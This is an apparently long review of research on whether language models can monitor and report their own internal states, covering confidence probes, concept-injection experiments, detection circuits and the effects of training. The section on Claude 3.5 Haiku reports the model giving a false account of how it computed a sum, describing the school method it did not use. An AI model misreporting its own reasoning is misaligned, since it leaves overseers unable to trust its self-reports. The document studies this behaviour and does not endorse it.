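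1. The person looks at a face and a circle on a screen. The researchers have told her to make the circle as large as possible, but not how to do it.
2. A scanner measures the pattern of activity in her brain.
3. The classifier turns the pattern into a score, which is higher the more closely the pattern matches the one that goes with liking a face.
4. The score sets the size of the circle, and she tries again.

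People learn by trial and error to produce the pattern that makes the circle grow. Researchers then check whether the training has also affected behaviour, for example whether the person now finds previously neutral faces more attractive. Other experiments have used the method to reduce fear responses.

People in these experiments can learn to control patterns that are distributed codes, even though they have no name for the patterns and no description of what the researchers are rewarding. This is evidence that a system can change an internal state on purpose without first being able to describe it.

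Learning to make the circle larger is much weaker evidence of monitoring, because the information about the person's brain reaches her through the scanner and the screen. Her brain might repeat whatever activity came before a large circle, as a rat repeats whatever it did before food arrived. A stronger test would be to turn the circle off after training and ask her to guess, on each trial, whether it would have been large or small. If she did better than someone who could see only the face, she would have some access of her own to the pattern of brain activity.

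## Language models' reports of confidence and of chosen activation patterns

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike a rat, to state its confidence in an answer. They can also read all of the model's activations and compare them with its reports about its own processing.

Work on language models' reports of confidence usually starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which found that large models could estimate how likely their answers were to be right, and could predict before answering whether they would know the answer. Aoki and colleagues point out that the quality of such estimates often depends on the wording of the request or on extra training.

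### Stated confidence and what probes recover

A model's reports of confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

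Small language models are poor at stating how likely their answers are to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews measurements of models with three to nine billion parameters. When researchers simply asked for a percentage, these models gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones at close to chance level, but probes trained on their activations scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions.

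The probes are simple. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard kind, which estimates the probability *p* that an answer is right from the activation vector *h*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Here *w* · *h* is a weighted sum of the activations, like the one that gave memory strength in the four-unit example, and *b* is a constant. The rest of the formula converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. More complicated probes did no better, which suggests that much of the recoverable information about correctness lies along a single direction.

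*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model wrote at the end of its reasoning. The model was overconfident whenever it gave more than 50%. Forecasts it put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true 44% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the model's stated probabilities and 4.4 for the probe. The probe also gave an estimate partway through the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer.

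Better calibration is weak evidence that a probe has found something the model cannot express. Researchers fit the probe to outcomes, which teaches it the right scale. A table that converted every stated "93%" to "70%" could also correct the model's scale without using its activations. But no such table could make stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones if it didn't already. The small models' near-chance scores on that distinction are therefore better evidence that their activations contain information missing from their stated confidence.

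One possible reason is that the two kinds of confidence lie along different directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one probe to predict how often the model is right and another to predict the confidence it states. The probes account for 55% and 85% of the variation, respectively, and their directions are at right angles. As with memory strength and familiarity in the four-unit example, one can change without the other, so the model's activations can shift to indicate that an answer is more likely to be right without changing the confidence the model is about to state.

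Some researchers doubt that a model's activations contain much information that its statements leave out. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes "mostly not". It cites experiments in which probes for truthfulness worked on tasks similar to their training tasks, such as other kinds of factual recall, but failed on very different ones. A probe that works only on trivia may be detecting something narrower than whether the model is probably right, such as how well known the subject of the question is. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request, yet most benchmarks use only one wording, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). The measured gap between a probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence therefore depends partly on which probe and which question the researchers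 chose.

Accurate probes and accurate statements of confidence are not enough to show privileged access, because both could reflect how hard the question looks to anyone. To test for it, researchers would have to compare the model's confidence with the predictions of an observer who saw only the question and the answer.

Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adjust their behaviour even when their activations predict success or failure. In one study they describe, a probe improved decisions about when to use outside tools, but an external program consulted the probe, not the model. They also describe more encouraging experiments by Christopher Ackerman, who adapted tests for animals into games that reward a model for using information about its own knowledge. The models did not have to state their confidence, and they could sometimes predict their own answers and use those predictions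 to choose a move. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise argues that confidence affects what models do.

### A default refusal and a false account of a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, takes to reach its answers. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from 30 million "features", which are artificial units that often respond to something people can describe, such as a word, a rhyme or a plan. They worked out which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model.

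One mechanism the researchers found controls whether Haiku answers a question about a person. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, but if Haiku recognises the name, other features suppress them and it answers. Haiku says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they activated the features for a known answer during the Batkin question, Haiku invented a sport for him.

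The mechanism also fails when no one interferes with it. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute this to the model recognising his name, which switched off the refusal, but having no suitable fact to answer with.

This is close to the feeling of knowing that keeps the woman searching for her former colleague's name. The features represent a fact about Haiku itself, whether it is familiar with a name, and they change what Haiku does next without an intermediate sentence such as "I know this person". This would count as both monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's terms. However, the Karpathy error suggests that the features track how familiar the name is, not whether Haiku can answer the question. Lindsey and colleagues are also cautious. They call such circuits "primitive"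 and put "metacognitive" in quotation marks.

In another of their examples, a model gives a false account of its own method. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. Some features estimate that the sum is near 92. Others act like an entry in a memorised table, giving a sum ending in 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9, and only 95 fits both results. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens.

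The explanation probably came from the many descriptions of addition in Haiku's training text. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings by the quality of the fabric. The features for the last digit also respond when Haiku works out the years of citations or fills in a spreadsheet, so the model uses them in its ordinary work but leaves them out when describing that work.

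Haiku sometimes reports its own steps correctly. When it computed floor(5 × √0.64), which is 4, the intermediate steps it gave matched the ones the researchers found inside the model. These examples don't show how common accurate or inaccurate reports are. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

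### Predicting a label taken from one's own activations

Confidence and arithmetic are things that people already have words for. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, wanted a test that would work for any direction in a model's activations, including directions without names. They borrowed the idea of neurofeedback from experiments on people, but gave the model its feedback as labelled examples in the prompt:

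1. They took 1,200 short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. They used half to find directions and kept the other half for the test.
2. They chose a layer and a direction, *w*, in that layer's activations.
3. They ran each sentence through the model, averaged the activation vectors over its tokens to get *h̄*, and computed its position along the direction, *a* = *w* · *h̄*.
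4. They labelled the sentence 1 if *a* was above the median and 0 if it was below.
5. They showed the model a series of sentences with their labels, explaining only that the label was a score for "the activation of your brain" while saying the sentence.
6. They presented a new sentence and checked whether the model gave 1 or 0 the higher probability.

In the four-unit example, suppose the direction is (1, −1, 1, −1) and a sentence produces the average pattern (0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6). The sentence's position along the direction is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the median is 0.3, the sentence gets the label 0, and the model has to work out from other examples what sentences with that label have in common.

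The researchers found some directions with a clear meaning by training a probe to separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. They found others, most of which have no obvious meaning, by principal component analysis. This standard method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first few components capture much of the difference between sentences, and the 512th captures very little.

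Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better as it saw more examples. It learned fastest and did best on the direction for moral acceptability. It did less well on the principal components, and worst on the later ones, though it stayed well above chance on many. Ji-An and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer, a classifier that received the activations themselves. The classifier did much better, so the activations contained information that the model did not report.

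The researchers also asked models to change their activations. In one version, the model wrote a new sentence to imitate a label, and its activations along the chosen direction shifted as instructed. In another, they supplied the sentence as well, so the model could not choose its words. The effect was much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers. Larger models generally had more control, and Llama-3.1-70B could sometimes push its activations beyond their normal range.

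Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their activity, which they called a "metacognitive space". To estimate its size, they tested whether a prompt aimed at one direction shifted activity along that direction more than along others, on average. It did for the components they tested up to the 32nd, but not for the 128th or the 512th. They therefore put the number of controllable dimensions between 32 and 128, whereas the activation vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries.

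That control was not very precise, even inside the space. For the early components, a prompt aimed at one direction usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did. The models may have been shifting the general character of their text, which changes many directions at once, rather than targeting a specific direction.

### Predictors that see only the text

A simpler explanation for the order of the results is that a direction with a clear meaning can be guessed from the sentences. If every sentence labelled 1 describes kindness and every sentence labelled 0 describes cruelty, a model can predict the next label just by reading the sentences. Aoki and colleagues describe a similar problem in an experiment where models had to report their own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Models that had been asked to write a crazy sentence tended to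 report a high temperature afterwards, whatever the actual setting was.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. For the principal components, they trained classifiers on the vectors that represent a sentence's tokens before the first layer processes them. They averaged these vectors over the sentence, so each classifier received little more than an unordered collection of words. Given the same number of examples as the language model, the classifiers still predicted labels taken from deeper layers at least as well as it did.

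To remove the meaning from the meaningful direction, the researchers shuffled the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" at random among the sentences and trained a new probe on the result. This probe still defines a direction, and every new sentence still has an exact position along it, but the position no longer corresponds to anything obvious in the text. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and a version of Qwen-2.5-7B then fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

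These results undermine the claim that success in Ji-An and colleagues' test shows access to activations. The models must still have used their activations, since a language model does everything through them. Ji-An and colleagues had written that their test need not reveal any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples. They valued the test because it lets researchers specify exactly which internal state a model has to report.

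A model's activations depend entirely on its weights and the text, so an outsider with a copy of the model could predict any label exactly from the input. Singh and colleagues discuss a proposal by Siyuan Song and others that accounts for this by limiting the outsider's computation. Under this proposal, a model has privileged access only if its reports are more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation or less. Averaging word vectors takes very little computation, so a model that does no better than a classifier using such an average clearly fails this test.

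### Reporting which of two answers is dominant

The sentences in Ji-An and colleagues' test are easy to sort by topic. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied an internal state that is harder to guess from the text. They gave models questions with misleading introductions, such as a claim that the Encyclopaedia Britannica names New York as the capital of France. While a model reasons about this question, it internally represents "Paris" and "New York" as competing answers.

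In this study, a "belief" is whatever representation guides the response, whether or not the model treats it as true. To measure how strongly each belief is present, the researchers copied an activation vector from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, that vector counted as containing Paris. The "belief dominance" of Paris is the share of vectors, across layers and positions in the reasoning, that contain it by this test. If 60 out of 200 do, the belief dominance is 0.3.

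The measure tracks something that affects behaviour. The difference in dominance between the two answers predicted the final answer in 90% of cases, while counting how often each appeared in the written reasoning predicted it in 73%. When the researchers added a vector containing the rejected answer, the probabilities usually shifted towards that answer. At a slightly higher strength, the vector changed the model's final answer in 28% of cases, compared with about 5% for random noise.

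The reporting test divided the dominance scores into low, middle and high. Each model saw 30 labelled questions and then had to label new ones without answering them. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were right between 42% and 54% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. On a different task, working out what a pronoun refers to, Llama barely exceeded chance.

Singh and colleagues also ran their control on these data. They trained classifiers on the raw word vectors for only two names, such as "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". This input left out the rest of the question, so it gave no sign that the question contained a false claim.

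| Predictor | Llama, known answer | Llama, suggested answer | Gemma, known answer | Gemma, suggested answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the suggested answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given the known and suggested answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

The classifiers learned from 450 questions and the models from 30, so the comparison is slightly uneven, but it shows that two names contain enough information to match the models' accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers learned how common the names are, since models recall facts about common names better and are harder to talk out of them.

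Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two further results that this control does not settle. They had each model predict its own labels and the other's on 356 questions where Llama's and Gemma's dominance scores disagreed. Each predicted its own labels better. Both models saw the same text, so this is better evidence of privileged access than accuracy alone. But a model need not have a state about another of its states to do this. It might begin to work out its own answer and base the label on that, which would predict its own labels better than the other model's.

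To test causation, the researchers changed the activations but not the text, adding a vector for the suggested answer while Gemma read the question. Gemma then labelled the dominance of that answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and became less likely to give the known answer a high label. On average over both models, the labels moved 0.52 of a step in the expected direction, compared with 0.09 with a vector for an unrelated name.

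The labels therefore depend on the content of the activations and not only on the wording of the question. But Singh and colleagues reply that the injected vector may simply change the model's representation of which names are involved, and that the model then computes its label from that representation. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that ordinary processing could explain the shift, and that they chose the vector with the same procedure that defines the labels.

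The timing is also a problem, because the dominance scores come from a run in which the model reasoned its way to an answer, while in the reporting test it gives a label immediately, without reasoning. It is therefore predicting what would happen inside it during a task it is not doing, just as a person who says "I'd hesitate over that one" may well be right without observing any hesitation.

The same study also looks for monitoring during the task. The researchers scored conflict as high when both answers were strongly and almost equally present, and told the model which to favour if they disagreed. When told to trust the user, Llama adopted the false suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When told to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11% and 7%. Llama therefore followed both instructions more closely when conflict was high, as it would if it noticed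 the conflict and responded to it.

A model's behaviour could also follow the amount of conflict between two answers even if no state in the model represented that conflict. Suppose the instruction adds a fixed push towards one answer. The push would decide the outcome when the two answers are almost level, but change nothing when one is far ahead.

### Changing an activation while the words stay fixed

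If a model can choose its words, it can change its activations simply by writing about something else. Ji-An and colleagues supplied the sentence in one version of their experiment, but this does not fully remove the problem. Aoki and colleagues point out that after a series of examples about kindness, a model may be preparing to write about kindness, and its activations could reflect this even while it processes the supplied sentence.

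Their own test removed the examples. They told a model to maximise its score in a 50-turn game while outputting only one given sentence. After each repetition, a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth turned the model's activations into a score from 0 to 100, and the model received only that number. In some games a higher probe reading earned a higher score, in others a lower reading did, and in others the score was random. An observer could not tell from the conversation what the score was based on, which makes this test much closer to neurofeedback in people.

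The readings often rose over the 50 turns under either of the two opposite scoring rules, and even when the scores were random. Without these comparisons, the researchers could easily have mistaken that drift for control. They then tested whether the final readings, and the models' descriptions of the sentence as positive or negative, differed between the two rules. Across four models, three topics and five layers, they found a significant difference in the right direction in 45 of 120 tests.

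That is far more than chance would produce, but the successes were uneven. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of 30 tests, while the larger Qwen3-32B succeeded in 6 of 30. Tests of sentiment succeeded 24 times out of 40, and tests of truth only 8 times out of 40. The effects were also small. In every case, the average readings from games that rewarded high readings and games that rewarded low readings differed by less than half a standard deviation. Even with a difference of half a standard deviation, a random reading from the first group would exceed a random reading from the second only about 64% of the time.

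Aoki and colleagues designed the test so that success would be good evidence of control but failure would not rule it out. One reason is that learning by trial and error requires variation. A person's brain activity varies from moment to moment even when they keep looking at the same face, so some patterns happen to produce a larger circle and the person can repeat them. A model that repeats the same sentence has little variation to learn from beyond what the growing list of scores produces.

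### What failure on arbitrary directions shows

Nothing in these experiments supports the view that a language model can inspect any pattern in its activations and needs only a few examples to learn which one to report. The shuffled-label result and the models' poor performance on the later principal components both count against it.

However, even a system with complete access to its activations would find the shuffled task hard. Suppose a system with four units sees (1, 0, 0, 0) with the label 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0) with the label 0. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) both fit these examples, but they give opposite labels to (0, 0, 1, 0), and nothing in the examples favours either. A few hundred examples leave the same kind of ambiguity when there are 4,096 weights to find. A learner can still succeed if the direction corresponds to a familiar idea or accounts for much of the variation,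 and models did well on those directions. They may have done poorly on the others because it is hard to work out which direction the researchers meant.

Training also puts no pressure on a model to link an arbitrary direction in its activations to what it says. A direction made from shuffled labels probably plays no role in the model's computation. Principal components are more likely to play one, but the method selects them by how much the activations vary along them, not by how much they affect the output. A direction with little variation can determine an answer even when later layers make no use of directions with much more.

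Similarly, a person could not report a weighted sum of the activity of a thousand randomly chosen neurons in her visual cortex, even though she uses those neurons whenever she looks at something. This failure would not show that her brain cannot monitor how reliable its own vision is, just as a model's failure on arbitrary directions does not show that its later processing cannot monitor states that people are unable to read. The rats in Lak and colleagues' experiment used their confidence to decide how long to wait, without having to label it.

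Some of the limits on reporting may also come from a lack of training. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. Plunkett's group trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly assigned weights for factors such as the size and price of a flat. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers later asked how much each factor mattered, the models' answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that governed their choices. Training the models to report weights accurately raised the correlation to about 0.75, on kinds of choice that this extra training hadn't covered. The models may have stored facts about their own preferences during training, rather than observing their decisions as they made them. But they did learn to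 report weights that their training text never included and that were stored somewhere in their connections, in a form nobody had decoded.

A better test for unreadable states would start with a direction that is known to affect the model's answers, has no known description, and has values that simple predictors cannot predict from the text alone. Researchers could then disturb that direction and check whether the model hedges or changes course. Singh and colleagues would count either response as evidence of monitoring, even if the model could not say what had prompted it.

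## Whether language models notice patterns inserted into their activations

If researchers change a model's activations but leave its text alone, nothing in the text shows which runs they altered. A model that can tell altered runs from normal ones must therefore be using information from its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this test concept injection. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025, and most later experiments follow its design:

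1. The researcher computes a direction *v* for a word such as "bread" by taking the model's activation vector for that word at one layer and subtracting the average vector for many other words.
2. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
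3. On injection trials, he adds α*v* to the activations at the same layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected an injection before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. The order matters because a model can also learn about an injection by reading its own words. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected nothing, began to describe its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

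Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the right strength and at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below the 20% success rate.

The model still failed to report most injections correctly. It usually denied noticing weak ones, though its answer sometimes showed their effect. In one case, it reported no injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections took over the answer or turned it into nonsense.

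### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a language model fails this test if it is only repeating what it learned in training.
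- **Internality:** the state influences the description from inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has registered a fact about its own state before it reports it, and does not simply turn the state into words.

To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating the neurons that make a model say "love" and asking it what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be true and would depend on the model's activations, but the model need not have recognised anything about its state before saying "love".

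This is why Lindsey asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. A push towards "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection to "yes", so some further step has to link the push to that answer. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, but says that his experiments do not demonstrate one.

Grounding and internality together are close to what Singh and colleagues call privileged access, and the fourth criterion is close to what they call second-order computation. Their hypothetical rule, which prints a warning whenever the activation vector is too large, would meet the first three criteria.

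### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines detection (reporting that something in one's state is unusual) with identification (reporting what it is). Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 trials without an injection and Llama only 50.

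At their best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, excluding incoherent answers. Correct identification peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected.

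If the models had partial information about the injected concept, their wrong answers should often be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On this view, when a model names the right concept, it does so because the injection is still making it more likely to mention that concept. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour.

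Three further experiments support the separation:

- In the first, the researchers made the model's previous reply consist of the concept word, where it would normally have been "Ok". This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, the odd word never caused a false alarm.
- In another, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.
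- They also measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the push needed time to overcome the habit of saying "apple".

These results are good evidence that detection and identification depend on different processes, but some concepts can still be easier to detect than others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that detection in another model, Gemma 3 27B, ranged from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments". The injected concept can therefore affect whether the model detects the injection, even if detection does not reveal which concept was injected.

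### Why an alarm without content matters

An alarm that indicates only that something is wrong could be a single quantity, like the strength of a memory or a rat's confidence in its choice. It needs no parts that a system can recombine. If models have such an alarm, they have a form of monitoring that does not require an internal sentence describing what happened to them.

A model's report of an injected thought may contain less information than it seems to. When Qwen says that it detects an injected thought about apples, its claim to detect a thought depends on its activations, but "apples" is usually just the guess it makes most often. Judging Qwen's self-knowledge by the detail of its reports would therefore overrate it.

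However, detecting a disturbance without identifying its content supports very little reasoning. A model that can do only this cannot work out which of its answers may be unreliable. It would need to link the disturbance to particular beliefs, which is the kind of binding that defenders of explicit structures have in mind. Detection without content is therefore a counterexample to the claim that all monitoring needs symbols, but it has little bearing on what reflection about reasons needs.

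### How an injection switches off a default "no"

Macar and colleagues, advised by Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They broke the model's activity into features, as the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had done, and found two groups of these features that seemed to work together.

"Gate" features push the model towards answering "no". They are most active without an injection and become less active when an injection pushes the activations far enough in either direction. "Evidence carriers" are most common in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes harder in the direction it responds to, and together they suppress the gates. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections.

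A simplified version with two carriers shows why the circuit needs both stages. Let *s* be how far an injection pushes the activations along some direction, so that *s* is negative if the push goes the other way:

carrier 1 = max(0, *s*)

carrier 2 = max(0, −*s*)

gate = max(0, 1 − carrier 1 − carrier 2)

Without an injection, *s* is 0 and the gate is 1, so the model outputs "no". If *s* is 0.8, carrier 1 rises to 0.8 and the gate falls to 0.2. If *s* is −0.8, carrier 2 rises to 0.8 instead, and the gate again falls to 0.2. A single weighted sum could not replace the two carriers, because a sum that rises for an injection in one direction falls for an injection in the other.

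Gemma sometimes detects both a vector and its opposite. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections. This counts against the idea that certain concept vectors just happen to push the model towards answering "yes".

They also reset the gates to their values without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, although the injected concept was still present. When they copied the gates' values from an injection trial into a normal run, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although there was none. Resetting the features that most strongly promoted "yes" made no clear difference.

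There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential. The evidence of an injection is therefore a distributed code, which a much smaller set of gates turns into a decision. The gates act like the fifth unit in the memory-strength example, which summed the other four and passed on the result. The circuit works whether or not anyone can describe what a given carrier responds to.

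It is less clear that the gates represent anything about the model's own processing. Many also respond to text that comes before negative answers to questions, so they may represent "the answer is no" rather than "my processing is normal". To show that the gates represent the model's state, researchers would have to find that they also affect other behaviour in ways that would make sense if the model's processing were abnormal.

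### What training adds

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model, and then train it to behave as an assistant. The base version of Gemma generated reports of an injection about 42% of the time, whether or not there was one, so its reports did not distinguish the two cases.

To see when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model often reported injections when there were none and could not tell injected runs from normal ones. The ability appeared only after preference training, in which the model sees two answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. When Macar and colleagues shuffled which answer counted as better, the ability nearly disappeared.

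Training on preference data from any one subject area produced some ability to detect injections, and no area was essential. The ability therefore seems to be a by-product of learning to prefer one answer to another, rather than something developers taught through examples of introspection.

Training may also hide the ability to detect injected patterns. When the researchers removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single vector and added it to the activations on every trial. Detection of concepts not used in training rose by about 75 percentage points, without any false alarms. The second result should be treated with more caution, because they trained the vector on correct reports of injections. They argue that the vector strengthens mechanisms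 the model already had, since the layers at which the model detects injections best hardly changed.

### Whether something changed, and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced the open question with a multiple-choice one. The model sees ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector to the activations at one of the words or leave all ten alone, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own output as evidence, and they do not need another model to interpret the answer.

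A model guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of injection trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. Their accuracy on unaltered lists varied more. With the labels 0 to 9 in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

Zou and colleagues traced these answers to attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named.

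The researchers tested this division by giving the gate heads the outputs they would have had after an injection at one word, and the router heads the outputs they would have had after an injection at another. Each model named the router heads' position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in no more than 5%. When the researchers instead reset the gate heads to their values without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried the position.

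The gate heads also do more than measure the size of a disturbance. Concepts that the models located easily and those they located poorly changed these heads by similar amounts, but the changes differed more in how well they lined up with what the heads respond to. This counts against the simplest kind of tripwire, a rule that checks only the length of the activation vector.

### Random directions as a test

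Concept vectors correspond to words, so a model that detects them may still be unable to detect changes that have no name. Several groups have therefore injected random directions, which have no known meaning.

Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100. Zou and colleagues made their random vectors exactly the same size as the concept vectors. The results below are for the labels 0 to 9 in their usual order.

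| Model | Right position, concept vector | Right position, random vector | Any position, random vector | Any position, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.8% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 6.7% | 25% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

The models scored below the 10% chance level on random vectors because they usually answered "none". They named a position about as often after a random injection as when nothing was injected (last two columns), so there is no sign that they noticed these injections.

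Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector, which should respond to any large disturbance. The disturbances here were large, with injected vectors three to six times as long as the activation vectors they were added to. The result also seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which the detector ignores content. The two are compatible if the detector responds only to certain kinds of change but its output does not identify which kind occurred.

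However, the comparison favours the concept vectors. The researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for those vectors, then searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located most accurately, but they did no similar search among random directions. In Llama and Gemma, the best layer was the first, where an activation vector still mostly represents the word itself, so an injection there is more like changing the model's input than disturbing its thinking partway through.

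Random directions are also a poor substitute for the unreadable states that arise naturally in a model, for much the same reason as the directions made from shuffled labels. Later layers must respond to any state that affects the model's answers, but training doesn't teach them to respond to an arbitrary direction.

The length of the activation vector makes this worse. In a space of *d* dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with any fixed direction by about 1/√*d*, which is 1/64 for Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-entry activation vector. A random push 64 units long would therefore usually move the activations only about one unit along any particular direction that a later layer uses, while a push of the same length along that direction would move them the full 64.

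A model could therefore ignore random vectors and still monitor states that no person can read. Better evidence would come from directions that the model uses but that have no obvious name. Lindsey came closer to this by injecting the opposites of concept vectors. The opposite of the "bread" vector has no clear meaning, yet at twice the usual strength Opus 4.1 noticed these vectors about as well as ordinary concept vectors. The words it gave for them showed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up.

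This is suggestive, but the opposite of a concept vector still lies along a line that the model uses for a nameable concept.

### Signals inside a model that answers "no"

A model may still contain evidence of an injection when it answers that there was none. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The text of that exchange was fixed in advance, so the model could detect the injection only from traces left in its stored activations for that text.

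The model's answers showed almost no sign that it could detect an injection, which raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's activation vector into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In the later layers, an injection made "yes" far more likely, with the largest difference at layers 58 to 62 of 64. The last two or three layers then sharply weakened this signal. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times its normal value.

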